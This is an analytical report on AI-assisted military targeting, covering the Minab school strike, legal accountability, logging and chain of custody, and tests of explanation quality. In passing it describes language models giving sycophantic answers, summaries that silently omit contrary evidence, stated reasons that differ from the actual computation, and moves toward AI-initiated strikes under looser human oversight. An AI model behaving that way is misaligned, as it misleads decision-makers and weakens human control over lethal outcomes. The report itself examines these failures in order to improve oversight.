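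A force the size of the American one could probably staff ten reviews at a time. Legal advisers who spent ten minutes on each nomination would need 57 working hours a day, or five people on twelve-hour shifts. But a headquarters may use the software to save on staff. Tom's Hardware reports that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the Iraq war. Twenty people working in pairs could keep ten reviews going, just enough for the average pace in Iran, but they would all have to work around the clock. At 5,000 nominations a day, probably no headquarters could give each one a forty-minute review, and somebody would have to decide which nominations get a proper check.

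### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

The sequence above assumes that a nomination waits until a person passes it on. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures US forces use to choose what to attack. The revision anticipates a different arrangement. Bloomberg reviewed the text, which is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018.

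According to that report, as carried by NDTV, a new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions. It envisages a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It also expects AI to corroborate data by comparing several platforms, which will work only if the platforms aren't all repeating one source.

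The same doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. An appendix says automation is no replacement for human thinking, and commanders remain responsible for complying with the law of war. The chapter calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

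If staff moved from initiating to monitoring, the system would have to warn them automatically about old footage or a conflicting report. An analyst who must approve a nomination can hold it up until the question about the trucks is answered, but one who only monitors has to notice the problem and intervene before the system moves on.

*Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reported on such a tool in June. An article reposted by SoylentNews quotes Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, as saying that by June Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence that no human had worked on. If that has happened, the recipient is the first person who can check the intelligence.

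*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Checks on the software also seem limited. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage. Without monitoring, an analyst may be unable to find out how well the current model version is performing.

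### The Multisource AI Scorecard Table

Intelligence agencies already have rules for work that others must be able to check. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), issued in 2015, sets nine standards for the reports of human analysts in the United States. The Multisource AI Scorecard Table, or MAST, applies them to AI systems. Blasch, Sung and Nguyen (2021), in *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation*, explain the standards, which would lead to questions like these about the weapons store:

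1. Sourcing: how good, how complete and how recent are the footage and reports?
2. Uncertainty: how unsure is the system, and why?
3. Distinguishing: which parts are evidence, and which are assumptions or judgments?
4. Analysis of alternatives: what else could the building be?
5. Customer relevance: does the output help with the decision at hand?
6. Logical argumentation: does the conclusion follow from the evidence?
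7. Consistency: has the judgment changed since last time, and what changed it?
8. Accuracy: does the output state clearly how likely its conclusion is?
9. Visualization: do the images and charts make the evidence clearer?

The eighth standard is hard for ranked lists to meet because it requires absolute probabilities as well as relative ones. Showing only that one building is more likely than the one below it would not be enough.

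Each standard gets a score from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent), for a maximum total of 27. Blasch and colleagues scored three existing tools as illustrations. A tool that matches chat messages to objects in video scored 17, with 0 for alternatives. They considered this acceptable for real-time monitoring, where there is little time to weigh options. WATCHMAN, a tool for long-term analysis, scored 25, including a 3 for alternatives because it lists its top 20 assessments. Blasch and colleagues leave users to decide what MAST score is good enough. Cohen and colleagues have design teams set a target score for each standard before they build a system.

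A tool can get a high total score despite scoring zero on one criterion. The scores also rate the tool as a whole, so a tool that scores 3 for sourcing may still produce a nomination based on a single old report.

Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, tested whether people work better with a system designed to score well on MAST. They built two versions of READIT, a program that summarises documents for intelligence analysts. The high-MAST version added features such as the original documents and a map of related topics, while the low-MAST version was closer to a black box. Analysts from the Department of Homeland Security had about an hour to find the cause of a terrorist threat in a fictional city, using documents that included red herrings, and write a 250-word report.

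The 11 analysts with the high-MAST version rated it 27.8 on a scale from 9 to 36, against 19.9 from the 12 with the low-MAST version. They also found it more credible and less risky to use. But when researchers compared the analysts' reports with the true answer, the high-MAST group scored an average of 2.82, against 3.33 for the low-MAST group, and the difference was not statistically significant. With so few analysts, the comparison is very imprecise. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published averages and standard deviations runs from about 2.1 points worse to 1.1 points better for the high-MAST group.

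A larger experiment had a similar result. Salehi and colleagues gave 146 airport security officers either a high-MAST or a low-MAST version of a face-matching program. The high-MAST group took 13.3 seconds per decision, compared with 11.3 for the low-MAST group. It was right 77% of the time, compared with 75%, but the difference in accuracy was again not significant. The high-MAST group reported more trust in the program on one of two questionnaires.

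This is a reason for caution in a targeting staff, because analysts who trust a tool more without doing better work with it may check less. MAST still seems useful as a list of what a tool ought to display. If a tool scored zero for alternatives, a headquarters would know that its own staff had to look for them, including the grain mill. But it should not treat a MAST score as evidence that the staff will notice a bad nomination.

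### Summaries written by language models

Language models make some of this checking harder. For example, twelve reports might mention the weapons store. Nine describe trucks at night, two say the trucks belong to the mill, and one says families sleep in the guardhouse. A model might summarise them as "Multiple sources report heavy truck traffic at a guarded site." That summary is accurate, but it leaves out the reports about the mill and the families, which might stop the strike.

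An analyst can catch an invented claim in a summary by checking its cited source. Omissions are harder to catch, because a report the summary left out has no citation to follow. If there are only twelve reports, the analyst can read them all. If there are 300 and six contradict the summary, an analyst who reads 20 at random has about a 34% chance of finding at least one of the six.

Manson lists hallucination and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, among the faults that the US military knows about but can't yet fix well enough. Sycophancy is a particular danger here because someone who asks for evidence that a building is a weapons store may get it whether or not the building is one. Asking the model for its reasons won't reliably reveal this, because the stated reasons may not match how it produced the summary.

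The staff could instead require every summary to include a section on contrary evidence, with links to the reports, and a list of the documents the model did not use. They could also test a model before relying on it by planting contrary reports in a practice file and counting how many appear in the summary.

Few studies have tested whether such summaries improve decisions. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI for work with public sources, describes one evaluation in which language models could draft structured reports, but none produced reports that analysts would accept on complex questions of attribution. None of the papers in the review measured whether analysts with AI support made faster, more accurate or better-calibrated decisions.

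## What must legal investigators be able to reconstruct?

Suppose the strike on the weapons store killed two families sleeping in the guardhouse, and investigators arrive two years later. The commander has left the army, the staff have moved to other posts, and engineers have replaced the model four times. The investigators have to find out what the system produced that day, and what each person saw and could have checked. Running the current model on the old footage won't reliably show any of this.

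### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) describes the failure, based on accounts from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017, and that the yard had play markings a year later. American records still classified the site as a Guard facility. One intelligence analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019, but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

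Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reports that in March the Pentagon opened a command investigation led by a general from outside Central Command, which had carried out the attack. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By September the report had been nearly complete for months. In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold it back until after the November elections, according to *Pentagon Report on Deadly Minab School Strike Delayed* from Al-Ahed News, a partisan outlet. The report does not appear to have been released since, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

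The fullest public findings come from the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that in September the mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks on the school and on a sports complex in the city of Lamerd. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, so the school was not collateral damage from an attack on the base. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report, and Central Command denies responsibility for the Lamerd strike.

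The mission and the Pentagon officials seem to describe different mistakes. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and did not verify it properly. The Pentagon officials describe an old classification that nobody corrected. Both accounts could be true, and the target file would probably show whether they are.

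No one has produced a final, independent count of the dead. Amnesty International (2026) collected the first Iranian figures, and YubaNet (2026) carried an early statement by UN experts. The International Commission of Jurists (2026) gave a higher total. Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* reports a later breakdown by the Minab prosecutor.

| Who gave the figure | Total dead | Children | Reported by |
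|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian judiciary's news agency, 3 March | No total given | "At least 110", though its 66 boys and 54 girls make 120 | Amnesty International |
| Iranian authorities, March | 168 | 119 pictured in a collage | Amnesty International |
| UN experts, 6 March | No total given | At least 165 schoolgirls, "reportedly" | YubaNet |
| International Commission of Jurists, March | At least 175 | "Mainly girls" | Its own statement |
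| Minab prosecutor, later | 156 | 120 (73 boys, 47 girls) | Tehran Times |
| UN fact-finding mission, September | More than 150 | About 120 | Global Issues |
| Press account of the Pentagon inquiry, September | More than 150 | At least 123 | Los Angeles Times |

In March The Jerusalem Post reported that 168 children were killed, but that is probably the total death toll, since both Iranian breakdowns add up to 120 children. The later figures agree fairly well but may not be independent, since the mission's numbers come from Iranian officials.

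### AI's part in the strike

According to the officials quoted by the Los Angeles Times, the school site was still classified as a Guard facility when it went into the Maven Smart System with other potential targets, and it came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare such lists. Before the attack on Iran, Maven did much of that work in several minutes. The officials also said that some Central Command personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Why they expected this is unclear. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

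That is weak evidence that AI chose the school. A "recommended" target could be one that a machine-learning model ranked highly, or one that people picked from a list the software only displayed. Press accounts give no score for the site and don't describe what explanation, if any, users saw. It is also unclear whether a language model was involved.

Other failures did not involve AI. The Pentagon had cut its teams for reducing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. No one from these teams reviewed the site, although such reviews had become routine. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the site.

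If Maven did explain its recommendation, the explanation may have accurately described the software's reasoning but been wrong about the building. "Recommended because it is a Revolutionary Guard naval facility" would have been such an explanation. The date when someone last checked the classification would have been more useful.

### Who investigates, and what they must prove

The forces that carried out an attack have the first duty to investigate it. The UN human rights office pointed this out days after the strike reported in Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. The Geneva Conventions require states to search for people suspected of grave breaches, such as wilful killing, and to bring them before a court. Customary law extends the duty to other war crimes. Not every civilian death gives reason to suspect a crime, but a force can't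 tell which ones do until it has the basic facts, so it has to preserve its records before anyone knows whether they will be needed.

Several kinds of inquiry may then examine the same strike.

| Inquiry | What it must establish | Usual standard of proof | Access to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal military investigation | What happened, and sometimes whether anyone broke the rules | Often "more likely than not" | Can order serving personnel to produce classified records |
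| National prosecution | That a particular person committed a crime under national law | Beyond reasonable doubt, in common-law countries | Can compel witnesses and documents at home, within secrecy rules |
| International Criminal Court | That a particular person committed a crime in the Rome Statute, with the required state of mind | Beyond reasonable doubt | Depends heavily on states' cooperation |
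| State responsibility | That conduct attributable to a state broke an international obligation | Varies with the court and the gravity of the claim | Each state mostly produces its own evidence |
| Outside fact-finding | Whether the facts support a finding that someone broke the law | Reasonable grounds to believe | Witnesses, satellite images, public sources and whatever states hand over |

An internal investigation has the best access, but its terms limit what investigators look for. In December 2026 the US Army finished an inquiry into an Iranian drone attack that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. An official quoted in WSOC-TV's *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* said the inquiry sought the facts of the attack rather than wrongdoing, and that looking for wrongdoing would have required a different approach. If the Minab inquiry has similar terms,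 a report that recommends no discipline wouldn't mean that investigators had looked for a crime and found none.

The International Criminal Court is "not currently an option" for Minab because neither the United States nor Iran has joined the Rome Statute, as the law professor Heidi Matthews explains in Tehran Times' *AI is shortening the “kill chain” in Iran war*. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction by special declaration, but that would also expose its own forces to prosecution.

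The fact-finding mission's original mandate, set out in a UN Human Rights Council (2024) document, includes preserving evidence for later legal proceedings. UN investigative bodies normally use the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", according to a 2025 UN Human Rights Council report. This is much lower than the standard for a conviction, which makes sense for a body that can't compel anyone to answer. Common Dreams' *UN Experts Say US War Crimes Likely in Iran School, Sports Complex* reports that the United States did not respond to the mission's requests for information.

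### Precautions

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the Protocol, but the ICRC considers these duties binding on every state as customary law. The article doesn't mention explainability, and whether it implies a need for explainable systems is a separate dispute.

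States generally read "feasible" as practically possible in the circumstances at the time. An investigator therefore needs to know which checks were available, how long each would have taken and how much time people had. In the weapons-store case, the staff had time to follow a truck back through the footage. The commander did not have time for that, but could have called the analyst to ask about the trucks.

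At Minab the changes to the site had been visible in satellite images for almost a decade, and comparing a recent image with the database entry would probably have taken minutes. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The staff could respond that they had little time to check, since US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That argument is weaker than it would be for a unit under fire, because the administration chose the timetable. The date the school entered the target list would show how long the staff had to check it.

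### Intent and knowledge

Criminal liability under the Rome Statute usually requires more than a failure to take precautions. Under Article 30, a person must mean to engage in the conduct, and must either mean to cause the result or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. The person must also be aware of the relevant circumstances, such as that the building is a school. In the Lubanga case (2014), the International Criminal Court's appeal judges interpreted knowing that a result will follow as foreseeing it as virtually certain, so awareness of a risk is not enough.

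An officer who sincerely believed that the school was a naval facility would therefore lack the knowledge needed for the crime of intentionally attacking a civilian object, however careless that belief was. The record of what was on the officer's screen could decide the case, because it would help the officer if it read "Guard naval facility, confirmed last month" and the prosecution if it read "Possible school, unverified".

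The UN mission applied a lower standard. In a passage quoted by Savage Minds' *School Deaths and Narco Killings*, it found "recklessness (dolus eventualis)", which broadly means going ahead despite knowing of a serious risk. The mission had some authority for this approach, since the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had also accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians. But Rona (2026) argues in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

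Investigators may find it difficult to establish who was aware of the risk. The mission's finding is about "the United States", but a criminal court would have to identify a person. The analyst who wrote the 2019 note knew that the site had changed, but the officer who approved the strike may never have seen the note. In a claim of state responsibility, the analyst's work and the officer's decision both count as conduct of the United States, so the gap between their systems does not excuse the state. In a criminal trial, the court could acquit the officer because of that gap, unless access logs showed that the officer had opened the note.

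### Command responsibility

Article 28 of the Rome Statute can make a military commander responsible for crimes by forces under the commander's effective control. The commander must have known, or should have known in the circumstances, that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes. The crimes must result from the commander's failure to exercise proper control, and the commander must have failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Civilian superiors face a more lenient test, which requires that they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

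Article 28 doesn't make a commander criminally responsible for every fault in the software. It requires a crime by a subordinate, who must be a person. If everyone who handled a nomination made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for which the commander could be held responsible.

Investigators need records from the months before a strike as well as the file on the strike itself, especially when there is a pattern across strikes. Suppose that a unit's targeting officers keep approving strikes on buildings they know to be homes, and the system's monthly report lists 40 warnings about residents that they dismissed. An investigator would need that report, proof that the commander received it, and a record of what the commander did next, none of which would be in a complete file on one strike.

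### The records

IEEE 7001, an engineering standard for transparency, grades systems partly by how much they log. The legal questions call for at least the following.

| Record | In the weapons-store case | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The footage and the twelve intelligence reports, with their dates | What information existed |
| Model and data versions | The model installed on Tuesday, and the protected-sites list as it stood that morning | Whether a known fault affected the result |
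| Settings | The lowest score that triggered an alert, and any filter on the reports | Why something did or didn't appear |
| Output | "Weapons store, 0.87" | What the system produced |
| Explanation displayed | The exact text and heat map on each person's screen | What each person could have learned from it |
| Times | When the score appeared, when the analyst opened the footage, and when the commander approved the strike | Which checks were feasible, and who saw what before deciding |
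| Human actions | Who asked about the trucks, who answered, and who approved the strike | Who knew and who decided |
| Overrides | Dismissed warnings, changed labels and rejected nominations | Whether people used their own judgment |

It is easy to forget to save the explanation shown on screen, because a programmer may assume that the software can generate it again later. At 2 megabytes per screen and ten screens per target, saving the screens for the 13,000 targets struck in Iran would take 260 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop drive. Drone footage needs far more space, so a force may have to keep only the footage that a target nomination relied on.

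Investigators also need records of nominations that caused no trouble. A targeting officer who approved the weapons store after five seconds may have studied it the day before. But if the same officer approved 400 out of 400 nominations, at five seconds each, probably nobody was checking them. Investigators can't tell these cases apart if the log keeps only the strikes that went wrong.

A complete log can show what was on a person's screen, but not whether the person read it. Investigators have to ask, preferably within days, because two years later a witness may sincerely misremember a later doubt as one they had at the time.

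A fair objection to recording everything is that staff may stop writing down their doubts if they expect them to end up in court. The 2019 note about Minab exists only because an analyst chose to write it. Air forces face a similar problem after crashes, and some keep statements to safety investigators out of disciplinary proceedings. That protects candour, but it can keep useful evidence from a prosecutor. The risk of self-censorship is much lower with automatic records of versions, outputs and times, since nobody has to volunteer them.

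### Explanations produced years later

If no one saved the commander's screen, a new explanation from a post-hoc tool, such as a heat map made two years after the strike, is weak evidence of what the commander saw. The original display may have used another method, cut the explanation down to one line, or shown no explanation at all.

An explanation generated after the event is weak evidence of what the model computed. Even with the original model and image, the result can depend on how the tool alters the input. Covering trucks in the image with black squares may give a different map of which areas mattered than covering them with bare ground. Each side's expert could pick the method that suits their client. If the model has changed since the event, the explanation may describe a computation that the original model never performed.

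The simple version of the weapons-store detector shows how misleading this can be. It started every building at −2.0, then added 2.4 for heavy trucks and 1.5 for a guarded gate. Suppose engineers have since retrained it, and the new version adds 1.0 for heavy trucks and 2.9 for a guarded gate. Both versions give the weapons store a total of 1.9, and therefore a score of 0.87.

| | Original model | Retrained model |
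|---|---|---|
| Score for the weapons store | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Score without the trucks | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Score without the guarded gate | 0.60 | 0.27 |

An investigator who ran the retrained model would get the right score and might conclude that the model had reproduced the original decision. But the new explanation would put most of the weight on the gate. The investigator might criticise the staff for not finding out who was guarding it, when their real mistake was not asking about the trucks.

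An explanation produced after the event can still give investigators a lead. If tests on a preserved copy of the model show that it often mistakes grain mills for weapons stores, investigators can ask whether the people who tested it before deployment should have noticed.

### Replaying the system

A replay runs the system again on the original inputs. To use a replay as evidence, investigators need the model weights, image preparation code, settings and databases that the system used on the day of the strike.

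Investigators can check a replay by running it on other cases from the log. The retrained detector would fail quickly, because it gives 0.27 for a building with trucks and no guarded gate, while the original model gives 0.60. If the replay matches all of 300 randomly chosen cases, then by the statistical "rule of three" the mismatch rate is below about $3/300$, or 1%, with 95% confidence. That supports using the replay for the disputed strike, provided the logged cases come from the same period and cover similar buildings.

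Language models are harder to replay because they often choose among likely words at random. Suppose investigators run the original model 50 times on the twelve reports about the weapons store, and 30 of the summaries mention the mill. They would know that a summary was more likely than not to mention it, but not whether the summary the analyst read did. Sometimes investigators can't attempt a replay at all, because the company has retired the model or the armed forces have switched suppliers.

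Since Minab, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted by the Los Angeles Times. If today's Maven flagged the school, that could be because the new functions work or because someone has since corrected the database, so it would not show that staff ignored a warning in February.

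A frozen copy from February would allow a more useful experiment. Investigators could correct only the site's classification and see whether the school still appeared among the recommended targets. If it disappeared, the old classification was decisive. Otherwise, they would have to look for another cause, such as the intelligence about the commander.

### Chain of custody

A court also has to know that the records are original. The chain of custody is the record of who collected a piece of evidence, where it was stored, who had access to it and each time it changed hands. For munition fragments, this means labels and signatures. Digital records need an additional safeguard because a person can alter a file without leaving a visible trace.

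The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing a single character in the file gives a completely different fingerprint. A log can link its entries by including each fingerprint in the next one:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the $i$-th record, $H$ is the hash function, $h_i$ is the fingerprint after that record, and $\|$ joins two items. If someone changes the 40th record, the 40th fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. This check works only if another organisation holds a copy of the latest fingerprint, since whoever controls the whole log could alter a record and recompute the fingerprints from that point on.

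Hashing can show that a record hasn't changed since the system sealed it, but not that the record was true or that the system recorded everything. For example, if the software logs "warning displayed" when it sends a warning, and the commander's tablet is offline, the log will be false but the hash check will still pass.

Clocks that disagree can mislead investigators in a similar way. Suppose the log records the commander's approval at 14:41:10, and a log on another server shows a warning about residents at 14:40:50. The commander seems to have given approval despite a warning twenty seconds earlier. But if the second server's clock was thirty seconds slow, the warning arrived at 14:41:20, after the approval. Investigators therefore need a record of how far apart the clocks were.

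### Classification and contractors

The people with the strongest reasons to examine these records are often the least able to get them. Outside investigators of the Minab strike can use satellite images, videos and missile fragments to help establish what hit the school and where it was aimed, but they can't learn from this evidence what was on a targeting officer's screen.

A targeting log may reveal informants, sensor capabilities and the conditions in which a model fails, so states have good reasons to keep it secret. But they can also use secrecy to hide embarrassing mistakes, and outsiders can't easily tell which they are doing. The army's report on the Kuwait attack is nearly 400 pages long, and more than 50 of those pages are completely blank, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). Even so, the families received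 enough of the report to see that its conclusion, that the army made "every effort" to prevent casualties, conflicts with some of the soldiers' sworn statements in it.

International courts have limited power to make a state disclose evidence. In the Corfu Channel case, which concerned British warships damaged by mines in Albanian waters in 1946, the International Court of Justice asked Britain for its naval orders. Britain withheld them, citing naval secrecy, and the court declined to draw any conclusion from the refusal. Article 72 of the Rome Statute likewise lets a state object to disclosing information that would harm its national security, though the state must first seek a compromise with the International Criminal Court, such as a summary or a closed hearing.

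Legislators may have more leverage over their own armed forces. Members of Congress demanded the Minab findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) sets out what Congress should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections for civilians. It would be worth asking the Pentagon to confirm that it has preserved the February version of Maven, along with its databases and logs. Officials could answer without revealing anything about a target.

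Contractors further complicate access to the logs. A company may host them, store them in a format that only its own software can read, or treat the model as a trade secret. It also has an interest in the outcome, since the logs could show that its product failed. Press accounts don't make clear who controls Maven's logs, but they describe Palantir employees, some former senior officers, working inside Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told the Los Angeles Times that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but that users often develop expectations that differ from the contract. To find out whether that happened at Minab, investigators would need the logs, the contract, the training materials and the messages between the staff and the company.

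An armed force can prevent some of these problems when it buys the system. The contract could require the company to keep every version used, to export logs in a readable format, and to suspend deletion as soon as anyone reports civilian harm. It could also require the company to send the log's latest fingerprint each day to an independent body, such as a court or an inspector general. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the log's contents, so it could be public. A court that opened the log ten years later could use the fingerprints to check whether the company or the armed force had since altered it.

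## Can the quality of an explanation be computed?

Investigators can use a sealed log to prove that the heat map in their file is the one the commander saw, but not that it described the network accurately. Engineers have several tests for that accuracy, and a computer can run them without anyone reading an explanation.

No test can directly mark an explanation right or wrong, because nobody has the correct explanation of a large neural network to compare it with. Schuster and Boge call this the ground-truth problem in *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025). Soldiers can search a building to find out whether it held weapons, but no search will show which pixels the network relied on. Testers have to look for indirect signs that an explanation is correct.

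### Deletion and insertion

The usual name for blanking out the highlighted part of an image is the deletion test. It measures how far the score drops:

$$\Delta(S) = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})$$

Here $f(x)$ is the score for the image $x$, and $x_{\setminus S}$ is the same image with the region $S$ covered. The drop is the original score minus the score after covering $S$.

Suppose the heat map for the weapons store highlights one-fifth of the image, around the trucks. Masking that area lowers the score from 0.87 to 0.31, a drop of 0.56. Masking a random area of the same size lowers it to 0.80, a drop of 0.07, which is a rough guide to the effect of masking any area that large. Masking the highlighted area had eight times that effect, so the score probably depends on something in it. That may not be the trucks, because the area could also contain a caption or an odd shadow. The test also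 doesn't show whether the building holds weapons.

A single random patch is weak evidence because it might have landed on an empty field, so a careful tester would try 99. If none lowered the score by as much as 0.56, a map that highlighted a random area would have had only a 1-in-100 chance of lowering the score more than all of them.

The figure of "eight times" also depends on the scale. The simple detector converts a total, $z$, into its score. Measured in $z$, the same two drops are 2.70 and 0.51, so the highlighted area has only about five times the effect. Both figures are correct, but testers should choose the scale before they see the results.

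The full test covers the image in steps, starting with the area the heat map ranks highest, and records the score after each step. The insertion test works the other way. It starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked areas first. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko popularised the pair in *RISE* (2018). Both tests summarise the results as the area under the curve, which is the average score along the way:

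$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{s_{k-1}+s_k}{2}$$

Here $s_k$ is the score after step $k$ of $n$. A good heat map gives a low area for deletion and a high one for insertion. These are invented results for the weapons store, in five steps:

| Test | Start | 1/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 4/5 | End | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, heat map's order | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
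| Deletion, random order | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Insertion, heat map's order | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Insertion, random order | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.45 |

The deletion and insertion tests are both worth running because a network may have more than one sufficient reason for its output. For example, a detector might give a score of 0.87 if it finds either trucks or a guarded gate, and 0.12 if it finds neither. In an image with both, covering the trucks would not change the score because the gate is still visible, so deletion would count against a heat map that correctly highlights the trucks. Insertion would count in the map's favour, because restoring the trucks alone brings the score back to 0.87.

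Masking can also mislead by creating unnatural images. A network trained on drone footage has probably never processed a yard with a black rectangle in it, so its score may fall because the image is unfamiliar. The random patches control for some of this, since they are also black, but a black patch in a bright yard may be more unusual than one in a dark field.

One precaution is to repeat the test with a different filling. If replacing the trucks with realistic bare ground lowered the score only to 0.60, the drop would be 0.27, and about half of the original 0.56 drop might have come from the black paint. However, software that fills in the missing ground might add another truck. Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed retraining the network on masked images so that masks would no longer be unusual. The test then examines a different network from the one in use, which was also the problem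 with the investigator's retrained detector.

### Fidelity of a stand-in model

Some tools explain a complicated model by building a simple one that imitates it. LIME, one of the best known, alters an input many times, records how the score changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The weights are the explanation. Its fidelity is how well the sum predicts the real scores:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j w_j\,(f(x_j)-g(x_j))^2}{\sum_j w_j\,(f(x_j)-\bar{f})^2}$$

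The $x_j$ are the altered inputs, $f$ is the real model, $g$ is the stand-in, and $\bar{f}$ is the weighted average of the real scores. The weights $w_j$ are larger for inputs that more closely resemble the original. A result of 1 means the stand-in predicts every score exactly, and 0 means it does no better than predicting $\bar{f}$ for every input.

*Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) applies the same idea to language models. Its tool alters the words of a prompt, measures how far the output shifts, and fits a weighted sum to estimate how much each word influenced the output. The thesis compares the tool's fidelity across models on the prompt "What is the meaning of life?", so the comparison does not show how faithful its explanations would be for twelve intelligence reports. Some results use 30 altered prompts and others use 60, so one explanation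 can require dozens of extra model runs.

A high $R^2$ applies only near the original input. The stand-in may imitate the detector very well on images that differ from the original by a few patches, but fail completely on an image of the next village.

### Stability under small changes

Two frames of drone footage taken a second apart look almost the same, and the detector scores them 0.87 and 0.86. Their heat maps ought to be nearly the same as well. A simple way to check is to list the ten most important squares in each map and compute the Jaccard index, which is the number of squares on both lists divided by the number on either:

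$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If the maps share seven squares, there are 13 different squares in total and the index is $7/13 = 0.54$. The index ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. Dehghani averages it over ten prompts to measure stability. A separate measure, consistency, tracks how much the explanation varies across repeated runs of the same prompt, which matters for models that choose words partly at random.

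A map that always highlights the centre of the frame would score a perfect 1 but be useless. Conversely, if the network is erratic and relies on the trucks in one frame and the gate in the next, a faithful heat map should jump between them, and it will score lower on the index as a result.

Some explanation methods are unstable even when the network's behaviour hasn't changed. Schuster and Boge cite experiments in which adding a constant to the input data made several kinds of saliency map (heat maps of which parts of the input mattered to the prediction) give wrong attributions, although the network's prediction stayed the same.

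The simple detector shows how this can happen. It records each sign as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Suppose engineers switch to recording 2 for present and 1 for absent, and lower the starting value from −2.0 to −2.9 to compensate. Every building gets exactly the same score as before. But one common method of attribution multiplies each input by its weight, and its results change:

| Sign | Attribution with 1 and 0 | Attribution with 2 and 1 |
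|---|---|---|
| Heavy trucks at night (present) | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Guarded gate (present) | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Signs that people live there (absent) | 0 | −3.0 |

The second version lists residents as strong evidence against a weapons store, although the footage shows no sign of residents. An analyst might reasonably conclude that the system had detected a family.

### Agreement between methods

Another approach is to ask two methods for an explanation and compare them. The simplest measure is the share of the top $k$ features that both methods pick:

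$$\text{agreement}_k = \frac{|T_k(A) \cap T_k(B)|}{k}$$

Here $T_k(A)$ is the list of the $k$ most important features according to method $A$. If two heat maps share six of their top ten squares, the agreement is 0.6.

The main alternative to LIME is SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It adds the features to the model in every possible order and assigns each feature its average contribution to the score. According to Schuster and Boge, some studies have found that SHAP and LIME rarely agree.

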